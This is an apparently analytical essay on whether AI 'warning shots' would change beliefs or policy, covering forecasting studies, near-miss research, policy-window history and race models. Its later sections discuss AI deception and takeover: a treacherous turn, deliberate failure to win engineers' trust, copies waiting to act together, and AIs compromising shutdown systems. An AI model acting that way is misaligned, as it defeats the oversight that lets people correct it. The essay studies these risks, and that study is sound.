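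Moving from 0.1% to 1% takes a likelihood ratio of about ten, so the sceptics were willing to learn from evidence. But they started so low that even strong evidence would leave them 99% confident that AI won't cause an existential catastrophe this century.

A laboratory finding that hurts nobody would move sceptics further than 10,000 deaths because it bears directly on what they doubted. Many of them didn't expect AI systems to seek power by default, and they distrusted theoretical arguments that nobody had demonstrated in practice. A disaster could come from misuse or an ordinary malfunction, so the number of casualties is a poor guide to how much it reveals about loss of control. The question also counted $10 billion of damage with no deaths. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the sceptics spent ten minutes on the single disaster and an hour on the evaluators' finding.

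The extra time made a large difference to answers to the question about two disasters. The sceptics' answer rose from 0.32% to 1.3%. The concerned group's fell from 37% to 17%, so the median participant now saw the disasters as a mildly good sign instead of a very bad one. Individual answers in the concerned group ranged from 6% to 90% in the longer version, a spread that any single figure for how people would react to a warning shot would hide. One possible reason for the low answers is that a world that had survived two such disasters would have been warned.

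The sceptics' other large shifts came from events that would show AI acting on its own against human wishes, or from progress in lethal technology. If an AI swung a democratic election without anyone directing it to, their median would rise to 1% or 1.5% (Rosenberg and colleagues give both figures). If a panel of top superforecasters concluded that a technology able to cause human extinction was at least 90% likely to exist by 2100, the sceptics' median would rise to 0.75%. Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard, so the panel's conclusion would remove one of their main reasons for confidence.

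One of the milder events in the table may already have happened. The question about disabling an expensive AI listed several kinds of power-seeking, including hacking on the AI's own initiative, which OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If OpenAI's attempts to stop them count as disabling the system, the sceptics' stated response would be to double their estimate from about 0.1% to 0.2%, a change few people would notice in conversation.

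### An alarm can widen the gap

Of the questions in the study, whether the evaluators would find anything would reduce disagreement the most, but mainly if they found nothing. A clear alarming event may therefore not bring the two sides together somewhere in the middle, though people sometimes imagine it would.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two people they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found that AI could replicate itself and evade deactivation, Blake would go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would be further apart. If evaluators had not found this by the end of 2030, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. The gap would shrink by about 5% on average, weighting each result by how likely the pair thought it was.

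Blake's forecast moves less than the median sceptic's, so this pair makes the effect look stronger than it would be for some others. But the medians also move mostly because of what doesn't happen. The concerned group's median stays at 25% if the evaluators find the dangerous abilities and falls to about 23% if they don't. Some of its members thought finding these abilities by 2030 would be reassuring, because it would mean evaluations worked. Others thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner.

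Each group would learn most from seeing experts of its own kind change their minds. If the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the sceptics' median would rise to 1%; otherwise it would fall to 0.02%. If at least three of five prominent alignment researchers said they had halved their own estimates, the median sceptic wouldn't move, but the concerned group's estimate would drop to 6%. The study's researchers suspect that participants were doing more than deferring to their peers. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably seen something that would change yours. An incident may therefore persuade sceptics mainly by persuading other sceptics first, which resembles Grace's account of how worry spreads through a group.

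Even with such small numbers, an event could change what sceptics are willing to do. One of them told the others, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance. Such people could support strict rules after an incident that left their forecasts near 1%, though they might also have supported them before it.

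### How far to trust stated updates

Participants were predicting how they would react to events that hadn't happened, and people may be bad at this. For example, the concerned participants mostly said that particular new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much. But six of the eleven lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of those six said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. An alarming event had made these worried people less worried, because they saw others responding to it.

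Conditional forecasts are also ambiguous. Someone who puts the risk at 17% after two disasters may mean that the disasters would make people more careful, or that a world with such disasters probably differs from ours in other ways. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants meant the second, so we can't use the figures to judge whether a warning shot would make the world safer.

People can also picture different events when they read the same question. Asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may picture it holding off a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless program that technically meets the definition. The sceptic may then report only a small change in belief because the event they imagined was minor, and might change their mind much more after a vivid one. Each group also had eleven people, so most of the rankings between questions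 are too uncertain to rely on.

The figures show fairly well where people thought they disagreed in 2023. The sceptics thought the disagreement was mostly about whether AI would behave as the theories predicted, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. An incident that bears on neither question is unlikely to change their minds, however much attention it gets. But we can't use their answers to predict how a parliament or the public would respond to a week of frightening news.

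### When a near miss is reassuring

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or defences. It is ambiguous evidence because it shows that disaster was possible but is also one more occasion on which disaster didn't happen. People can easily consider only one of these facts.

Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested how near misses affect people's responses to hurricanes and floods. In experiments they published in 2011, people who read that they had escaped harm from earlier storms by luck were less likely to buy flood insurance than people who did not read this. This held for both ordinary participants and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. The researchers then asked participants whether they would evacuate before a hurricane, and varied the stated probability of damage. Information about near misses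 still had a strong effect. People seemed to treat luck as a sign that they were resilient.

In 2012 the same three researchers showed that the effect can reverse, depending on how people interpret a near miss. Participants who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of experience of these hazards.

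Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's computers, and an engineer who happens to be working late notices and cuts it off. The company could truthfully announce that its staff contained the incident within an hour and no patient was harmed. It could also truthfully announce that the agent was one step away from the drug-dispensing system, and that on most nights nobody would have been watching. Judging by the experiments, the first announcement would tend to make people less careful and the second more careful, so whoever first describes a near miss publicly has a lot of influence over whether it works as a warning.

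Reassurance is sometimes justified. If an automatic safeguard had stopped the agent as designed, people would have had some evidence that the safeguard works. It would be a mistake to take the same comfort from the engineer's late shift, because there may be no engineer working late the next night. With AI, outsiders will often find it hard to tell these cases apart, because the company that had the near miss also holds most of the records.

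The hurricane results may not carry over to AI. The participants mostly made choices in imagined situations, about recurring hazards they already understood. With a new technology, a near miss might be what first makes someone realise there is a hazard, and then even a poorly described near miss could increase caution.

### Warnings in the news, and how long the effect lasts

Experiments have tested how AI warnings affect the public, though with headlines, not real incidents. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in 2025 with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks. They did not make people less worried about immediate harms, the effect some critics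 of such warnings had feared. Participants remained far more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

So a warning can raise concern even when it reports no new event. This is encouraging for people who want to sound an alarm, but it also means that increased worry after an incident isn't good evidence that people learned something from it. The coverage might have worried them about as much without the incident. People can also become more worried about AI because a headline brought it to mind, without thinking that catastrophe has become any more likely.

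Surveys repeated over time can reflect the effects of real events but can't separate one event's effect from another's. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in spring 2023 than in late 2021, but ChatGPT's release was only one of several things that had happened in between. A better test would survey the same people before and after an incident, and compare those who had heard about it with similar people who had not.

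An event that was good evidence of danger on the day it happened is still good evidence three years later, unless people have since learned something that explains it away. A true Bayesian would therefore keep the updated belief, but real people let such lessons fade. In a 2014 study of US flood insurance, the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of households with a policy jumped in the year after a flood and then gradually fell back to its earlier level. This pattern was consistent with people updating sensibly but then forgetting, or never having known about earlier floods, perhaps because they were new to the town.

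Gallagher also looked at communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. Insurance purchases rose there too, but only by about a third as much. Unless an AI incident directly affects very many people, most people, including most legislators, will learn of it through the media, like the residents of those unflooded communities.

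## How does an event lead to rules or restraint?

Alarmed legislators may still pass no law because there is no bill to vote on, the two chambers want incompatible bills, or the few people who can block a bill have no reason to let it through. Political scientists have studied this gap between attention and action for decades, often using ideas from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*.

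Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions, which dates from 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the model, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Someone may have a solution for years before finding a problem to attach it to. Kingdon applied the idea to the US government and described three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems. The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists draft, criticise and revise. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

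A policy window is a period in which the three coincide, so that a law can pass. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Current Trends in Multiple Streams Research*, describe it as often fleeting. Windows close when attention moves on, the people in office change, officials feel that a hearing or a small measure has dealt with the matter, or nobody has a usable proposal.

A disaster acts mainly on the problem stream. Attention can jump to a new problem very quickly, but Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are both willing and able to solve it. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a major port for a week and the transport minister wants to announce something by Friday. If officials have spent two years drafting a law that makes AI developers pay for outside testing, the minister may well announce that. If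 the only finished draft concerns faked videos, the minister may announce that instead, even though it addresses a different problem.

### Which events get attention?

Kingdon counted many things as focusing events, including disasters, powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland thought this was too broad (Birkland 2018) and used a narrower definition. *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl 2005), a student paper on Birkland's work, lists the criteria. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and people must be able to reasonably describe it as harmful or as a sign of greater harm to come. The harm must fall on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at about the same time.

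The last criterion matters because officials and companies that hear the news early can prepare their own account of it. Many AI incidents don't meet this criterion. A company that catches a model deceiving its testers, then describes the episode in a technical report months later, has had that time to decide how to present it. Gradual harm doesn't meet the criterion either, however large it becomes, because people don't all hear about it on the same day.

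In *After Disaster*, Birkland asked why some disasters change policy and others don't. He compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and coded who testified about them before Congress and in what tone. Earthquakes and hurricanes both destroy towns, but their politics differed. Seismologists and engineers had organised around earthquake safety, and they used the attention after an earthquake to ask for research and better preparation. No comparable group had organised around hurricanes, so discussion afterwards was largely about relief.

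Organised groups also fight over whether an event shows a wider problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster. After an oil spill, for example, environmentalists may blame national energy policy, while the shipowner blames one crew's mistake.

### The Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Television viewers around the world saw seabirds and sea otters covered in oil. The spill met all of Birkland's criteria. Seventeen months later, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whose final version had passed the Senate 99 to 0 and the House of Representatives 360 to 0.

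Congress had been arguing over such a law for about fourteen years. The main obstacle was a dispute over states' powers. The House, supported by the oil and shipping industries, wanted a single federal law on liability for spills that would override the states' own rules. This would also have let the United States join international agreements that capped what shipowners had to pay. Senators from coastal states, including George Mitchell of Maine, refused to give up their states' power to make polluters pay more, and each side preferred having no law to accepting the other's version.

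An earlier wreck had not ended this dispute. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant broke up off Nantucket, Massachusetts, and spilled more than 7 million gallons of oil. The wind carried most of it out to sea, so there were no ruined beaches to film. Congress tightened the safety rules for tankers in 1978 but did not pass the liability bill.

By 1989 Kingdon's other two streams, policy and politics, were much more favourable to a new law. Congress had a long series of draft bills to work from. In 1986 it had even created a fund to pay for cleaning up spills, but had not authorised anyone to spend money from it. Mitchell had become Senate majority leader in January, two months before the spill, and it had become awkward to hold up a bill to protect oil companies from state law. Three more spills in American waters within about a day of each other, in June 1989, probably helped to keep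 the policy window open. The final act left the states free to impose stricter liability, raised the federal liability limit for large tankers from $150 to $1,200 per ton, required new tankers to have double hulls, and made the clean-up fund usable.

The ship's captain had been drinking, and the spill could easily have been blamed on him alone, with punishing him as the obvious remedy. But environmental groups and legislators had argued for years that weak liability, single hulls and poor preparation made a bad spill likely sooner or later, so they could immediately offer another explanation.

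People often cite the spill because it led to a law, so it isn't evidence of how often such events do. It was also a fairly easy case in one respect. The Oil Pollution Act made shipping oil more expensive but didn't require anyone to stop, whereas many people who hope for an AI warning shot want companies to halt their most profitable work.

### Risk awareness moments

In April 2023, Oliver Guest of the research group Rethink Priorities proposed a related idea for AI, the "risk awareness moment". *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* defines this as a point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. Such measures could include national regulation, agreements between countries or companies, or action by national security agencies, and might cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

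Guest's term covers more routes to alarm than "warning shot" does. Concern might come from something an AI did, from a popular book, or from worried colleagues persuading one another. It might also build so gradually that nobody could say when it became high enough. The term applies once people can seriously discuss a measure that would previously have ended a politician's career. Some groups may never reach this point, for example if AI improves so fast that the public has no time to change its mind.

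He gives three reasons why governments and companies might do too little even after they fully understood the danger. First, good measures may take too long to put in place, because an AI that could cause a frightening disaster might already be close to one that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Second, people who realise how dangerous advanced AI is may also realise how useful it could be. Someone who expects it to extend their life by decades may accept a considerable risk to get it sooner. Third, two countries that both want an agreement may each refuse to sign because they expect the other to cheat.

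In Kingdon's terms, a risk awareness moment provides a recognised problem and some of the political will, but not a proposal. Guest's first reason is therefore an argument for drafting bills and designing inspections before anyone is alarmed, as the seismologists did. His third reason is harder to prepare for because another country also has to agree.

### Soares's doubts about governments

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that even a large shock would do little. In early 2021 he advised people to treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI by trying to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more infectious or deadly. He reasoned that if governments wouldn't act on this after a pandemic, they wouldn't act on AI. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture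 Much* (2022), he reported that campaigners had achieved approximately nothing.

Soares's argument depends on the ban being much easier than controlling AI. Few scientists do the research, public money often pays for it, and he saw little benefit in it. AI companies have enormous economic forces behind them, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. By his reasoning, a government that failed to ban the research would also fail to control AI.

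Soares considered two ways to remain hopeful. One is that AI might go well with only small and imprecise help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. The other is that governments might listen once the people giving sensible advice are older and more senior. He had some sympathy for this, but thought anyone relying on it had to explain why those people would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

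Kokotajlo, the forecaster who proposed the demanding definition of a warning shot, replied in the discussion below the essay that COVID-19 was only one example, and that a government can be good at one thing and bad at another, even when the first is harder. He suggested there might still be something like a 10% chance of getting the government to behave sensibly about AGI. Another participant pointed to nuclear weapons, which have spread very slowly although many countries had strong reasons to want them. If limiting their spread was harder than banning gain-of-function research, then failure to ban that research does not guarantee that governments will fail at something harder.

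This reply shows that Soares's inference can fail, but nuclear weapons may not be an encouraging comparison for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring them, and could pressure their allies. Somebody in the same discussion recalled a finding by Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had turned out to be of limited use in modern war, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but companies and governments want advanced AI very much.

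*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a reply to another writer's similar argument, disputes the comparison with the pandemic. It argues that the public treats a disease as a natural event with nobody to punish, but that if people could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, politicians would compete to condemn it and would impose very expensive rules on anything similar. The post offers the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as a closer parallel. The author doesn't expect the response to be wise, and compares it to the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included new security agencies and a war in the wrong country.

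So the two sides are partly discussing different outcomes. An angry legislature could easily make AI research slower and more expensive without making the most dangerous part of it any safer. One person who replied to the post worried that Congress would accidentally outlaw useful safety methods, and that researchers would stop thinking about the ethics of their work once they had forms to fill in. Another would have been more hopeful about a disaster 20 to 40 years before AGI, because that would have left time to change how technical people talk about the danger.

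### Would companies respond if governments didn't?

Alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah told Soares that they had never expected warning shots to work mainly through governments. They hoped that a clear demonstration would persuade AI companies to put more effort into safety and to adopt particular techniques. This requires no legislation, and the people who need to be persuaded already understand the technology.

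Thomas Larsen, another participant, estimated the probability of each step in this route. He gave less than a 10% chance of a warning shot. If there was one, he thought it about 80% likely that developers would move substantial resources into alignment and become more cautious. If they did, he gave about a 70% chance that this would be enough to produce safe AGI in time. Together, the last two estimates imply about a 56% chance that a warning shot would lead to safe AGI in time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website where the discussion took place, doubted the 80% estimate so much that he offered to bet against it.

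Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made his own estimate before he read Larsen's. He began by supposing that things would end in disaster without a warning shot, and asked how likely it was that one or more would change this. He multiplied four probabilities:

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%.

The 75% is the chance of a warning shot. The 50% is the chance that people concerned about AI risk have a good plan ready, and the 35% is the chance that they have enough influence to carry it out. The 5% is the chance that the plan then makes the difference. Multiplying the four gives about 0.66%, which Lifland thought was quite a lot for such a large problem.

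The two results differ greatly, but they aren't directly comparable because Lifland considered only worlds that were otherwise doomed, while Larsen included worlds that might have turned out well anyway. Both called their numbers rough. Lifland's multiplication is still useful because it separates an event from the plan and the influence needed to exploit it, as Kingdon's streams do. If a good plan were certain, his final figure would double.

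*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises another difficulty. It describes the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to identify the probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and redesign the cabin. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually can't trace the fault like this, so they train it further until it misbehaves less often. A frightened company may therefore be willing to learn from an accident and still not know what to change. This weakens Hubinger and Shah's reply, though such a company could always slow down.

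### Does the explanation have to come first?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to people talking about warning shots as though they will come to the rescue. She mainly argues that a disaster teaches little to people who had no explanation for it beforehand. For it to work as a warning, people must already know that such evidence would confirm the danger, they must recognise it quickly, and it must suggest what they should do next.

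She imagines an AI that controls the equipment in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients died. One hospital reports a power cut, and another blames a faulty software update. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped following the story or settled on another explanation. Some who accept the truth start arguing about whether such patients should be kept alive at all. The next such story worries people less, because they feel they have heard it before.

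Leicht, a writer on AI policy, makes a similar argument about timing in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. He points out that a cyberattack planned with AI might look like the work of an unusually good criminal gang. People would first deal with power failures and ransom demands, and would ask how the gang became so capable only much later. By then, legislators might already have ordered companies to buy better firewalls. He recommends investing in ways to identify AI's role quickly, because the opportunity to act opens when the harm occurs, not when an inquiry publishes its report.

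Leicht also worries that the first big event will be the wrong one. Once politicians have taken positions and passed laws in response to, say, a fake video that causes a stock market panic, a later and more relevant event may have less effect. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border before the Second World War, which the Germans went round in 1940. However, an earlier event doesn't always weaken the response to a later one. The Argo Merchant oil spill did not prevent the Exxon Valdez spill from having its effect thirteen years later.

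The history of oil spills mostly supports Elmore. Campaigners had an explanation and a remedy before the Exxon Valdez spill. *Will there be warning shots?* gives a less comfortable example, the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq's government had very little to do with the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow it and used the attacks as an opportunity. A prepared group may be able to exploit an event that barely supports its case, which is reassuring only to people who trust that group. For example, politicians who were already worried about more capable AI could use a minor accident to ban it.

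But Elmore's condition is probably too strict if it means that the public needs a theory of AI in advance. She describes ChatGPT as her own warning shot. It led her to leave her field and start PauseAI US within months, because she already had detailed ideas about language and computers. She says it also startled people who had just assumed that computers couldn't talk like that, so an ordinary expectation can be enough to make an event surprising. Knowing how to respond takes more preparation, but a few hundred legislators and officials can do much of that for everyone else.

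Elmore also thinks it is wrong to hope for warning shots. In her view, people who want to prevent disasters should not wish for one that kills several thousand hospital patients, and she suspects that this hope lets them put off the hard work of persuading people. One reply to her was to hope instead for "windows of opportunity", which can open without anybody being hurt. Another was that engineers need real accidents to study even when everyone already wants safety, just as aviation investigators learn from plane crashes.

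People can hope that any disaster will be small and instructive without wanting one to happen, just as a doctor can hope that a heavy smoker's first heart attack will be mild without wanting the patient to have one. Elmore's practical complaint still applies, because a doctor who counts on a mild heart attack may not bother to talk to the patient about smoking. The reply about windows does suggest that, if opportunities come suddenly, it makes sense to keep detailed proposals in reserve and to avoid losing credibility by making demands that nobody will yet accept.

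### Does a worse disaster slow a race?

All these arguments assume that a developer who fears a disaster more will try harder to avoid it. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that this can fail in a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he first released in December 2025, considers two countries competing to deploy AGI. The leader deploys it and the follower does not. Their expected payoffs are

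leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Here V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the prize, and I is the leader's investment. D is the cost of a catastrophe to each side. The follower pays it too, because a catastrophe would be global. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

advantage of leading = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

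Because D has dropped out, Tan concludes that a country will deploy as soon as leading beats following, however terrible it thinks a catastrophe would be. His "suicide region" is the range of V in which a country deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Raising D only widens this region, so a warning shot that merely convinces both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought won't slow them down.

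In a simpler example, two developers compete for a prize worth 50, and each has an even chance of winning it. There is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each loses D, whether or not one of them stops. A developer that stops has an expected payoff of −0.2D, and one that races has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 50 − 0.2D, or 25 − 0.2D. Racing is better by 25 however large D is, because stopping does not change the chance of disaster.

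Now suppose that joining the race raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 25%. Racing is worth 25 − 0.25D and stopping is still worth −0.2D, so the advantage of racing is 25 − 0.05D. At D = 100 the advantage is 20, so the developer races. At D = 500 it is zero, and at D = 1,000 it is −25, so the developer stops. The size of the disaster affects the choice again because stopping makes the disaster less likely.

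In Tan's comparison, one side's restraint never lowers the risk, because leader and follower face the same deployment at the same time. But his own formula suggests that restraint could lower the risk if it led the other side to spend longer on safety research. He assumes that the chance of a safe AGI is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1 per year, the chance of catastrophe is 61% after five years of research and 37% after ten. A country that no longer had a rival close behind might take the extra five years. If it didn't, Tan would be right that the rival's restraint doesn't lower the risk.

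Restraint could increase the risk if the more careful developer stops. In Tan's model, a country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to lead, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. In the simpler example, if a developer thinks its participation lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, its advantage from racing becomes 25 + 0.05D, which is 30 at D = 100 and 75 at D = 1,000. The same warning shot could then lead one company to stop and another to speed up. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, as people who have justified going faster on the grounds that they care more about safety than their rivals do. An accident that shows a company its own safeguards don't work would do more than a larger accident at a rival to weaken its belief that it is the safer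 developer.

### If both sides could stop

The race argument assumes that the rival is going ahead. Suppose instead that disaster is impossible if both developers stop, and that a developer racing alone is certain to win the prize but still creates a 20% chance of disaster. Each developer's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| You race | 25 − 0.2D | 50 − 0.2D |
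| You stop | −0.2D | 0 |

If the rival races, racing is still better than stopping by 25 at any D. But if the rival has stopped, the value of racing alone is negative once D is above 250, and falls to minus 150 at D = 1,000. Above 250, two developers who had both stopped would each want to stay stopped, provided each could be sure the other would too. When D is between 125 and 250, both would prefer a joint stop to a race, but each would be tempted to cheat, so they would need an enforceable agreement.

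This resembles a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation. As Tan reports it, the study found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the study models the situation before a race begins, whereas he is concerned with a race already underway, in which each side expects the other to accelerate. The two models do differ in this way, but that expectation need not be permanent. It might change after a warning shot that both sides witnessed and that each knew the other had taken seriously. Each side would also need a way to check that the other had stopped.

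### What would liability change?

Tan proposes adding a cost that falls only on the side that deploys. A developer would hand over a large sum before deployment and lose it if it deployed an AGI that independent inspectors had not certified as safe. It has to pay in advance because after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect. The follower pays nothing, so this cost does not cancel out.

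Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be 2D to make a developer fully account for the harm to both sides. He admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but says that smaller sums would still delay deployment. He writes that the developer loses the money if it deploys without a certificate, whatever happens next, but in his equation it pays only if the AI turns out to be misaligned.

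The timing of the penalty matters a great deal in the example in which stopping does not affect the risk. A developer gains 25 by racing and has a 50% chance of winning. If it loses its deposit whenever it wins and deploys without a certificate, a deposit above 50 deters racing. If it loses the deposit only when its own system causes a disaster, which happens 10% of the time, the deposit has to exceed 250. An inspection rule that applies before any harm can therefore deter racing with a fifth of the deposit that a penalty after a disaster requires, assuming that inspectors can tell whether the system is safe.

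Tan also proposes sharing the prize. If the winner had to give half of the gains to the loser, S would be 0.5 and nobody would gain anything by coming first. But he concedes that a country facing total defeat might think even a very large deposit worth paying, and might refuse to share for the same reason.

He accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments adopt such measures. The Oil Pollution Act is a modest precedent. It raised liability after a disaster and required the owners of large ships to prove in advance that they could pay up to the new limit. Congress could apply those rules to foreign tankers because they had to enter American waters to deliver their oil. A foreign developer can deploy an AI without entering a country's territory, so a liability law passed by one government after a warning shot may restrain only the developers within its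 reach.

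## Will a warning shot come before a catastrophe?

A liability law passed after a warning shot won't help if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how that could happen. In his story, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AIs, so engineers build smarter ones, which have fewer accidents. After years of this, people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then develop a much more general AI and test it in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the outside world. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out.

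Bostrom describes a scenario he calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would stop it if it didn't, and openly pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it. Until then, an AI that shares its developers' goals and one that is waiting to become strong enough would behave in the same way. Good behaviour reassures people in Bostrom's story, even though it is hardly any evidence of which kind of AI they have.

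An AI could make a treacherous turn without years of deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Nobody could have caught it deceiving them before then, because it had nothing to hide. An apparent warning shot could also make people less careful. Bostrom suggests that an AI might break down on purpose, in some interesting way, so that the engineers who study the failure put more trust in their next system, which might have similar goals.

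*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same danger. By the time anyone discovers that an AI has been faking good behaviour, the AI could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems designed to shut it down.

### Too weak to frighten, too strong to fail

In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that we probably won't get a warning shot by his strict definition. The AI would have to be capable enough to do frightening damage, yet weak enough to fail if it tried to take over. He thought this range was very narrow, and that an AI within it would probably realise it was too weak to succeed and wait. The most plausible exception he could think of was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which tries to escape with only a 1% chance of success and gets part of the way. He put the chance of something like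 this happening at about 5%.

A narrow range of ability could still take a long time to cross if progress is slow. Kokotajlo was also asking for a single event that would convert half of all sceptics. Paul Christiano replied that he expected plenty of lesser failures, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. These would be absent only if nearly all AIs wanted to take over the world and nothing less, which he thought perhaps 10 to 20% likely.

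But Christiano's reply is only partly reassuring. He thought it much more likely that people would gradually eliminate the ordinary failures, until the only ones left were those in which an AI waits for its chance to betray people. The earlier failures would then have been a warning, but it would help only if people were willing to conclude from something like embezzlement that an AI might do something worse.

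### Would similar AIs wait together?

Evan Hubinger argued that a deceptive AI may give no warning because the most advanced AIs will probably resemble one another. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so a company that has trained one will run many copies. Other companies will buy access to it or imitate the method that worked, since a failed training run is expensive. So all the advanced AIs in use at a given time will probably be about equally well aligned with their developers' intentions. (Christiano told him in conversation that he expected this too.) If the first such AI is deceptive and its developers miss the deception, the copies could all wait to act until they could do so together and nobody would be able to recover.

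Suppose 100 unrelated AIs each have a 1% chance of giving themselves away in a year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If they are 100 copies that always make the same decision, the chance is only 1%. For real copies, the chance would be between these two figures, because they would work for different people and see different information.

Similarity between AIs also removes some reasons to hurry. A deceptive AI that doubts it can succeed might still act early if it expects a rival AI to act first, or if its developers are about to replace it with one that has different goals. Neither reason applies to an AI whose rivals and successors all share its goals, so it can wait.

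Rohin Shah disagreed with Hubinger. Companies adapt the same basic model to very different tasks, and Shah expected this to affect how well aligned the resulting systems were. He also pointed out that humans are very similar to one another and still fail to coordinate. Above all, he thought Hubinger was assuming that AIs as a group would suddenly jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a flawless plan. If they improved gradually, they should at some stage try to deceive people and fail.

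Kokotajlo argued that a catastrophe could come without a warning shot even if AI abilities improved without a sudden jump. He compared the AIs to a ship's crew considering mutiny. The crew can gradually become more hostile and better organised, and the captain may still hear nothing, because they know to keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. The outcome depends on which abilities come first. If AIs learn to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would work before they are able to take over, their first attempt may succeed.

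Shah accepted that there might never be a failed takeover, but asked why AIs wouldn't deceive people about smaller things, as humans constantly do. He estimated how likely various warnings were, assuming that progress was gradual and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AIs could do each kind of damage. He gave 95% to minor deceptions that mostly embarrass a company and 90% to offences such as running a Ponzi scheme. He gave 60% to an event on the scale of an AI blowing up an enemy building while hiding the plan from its own users, and 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world.

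Much of the dispute was about definitions. Hubinger used "warning shot" to mean real harm from a deceptive AI already in use, and he did not expect one. He agreed that developers would probably catch a model too clumsy to hide its deception and not release it. Shah counted catching such a model as a warning shot if it could persuade experts, and Kokotajlo moved towards Shah's definition. They still disagreed about how much caution such a minor warning would produce.

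### Why something would probably go wrong in public

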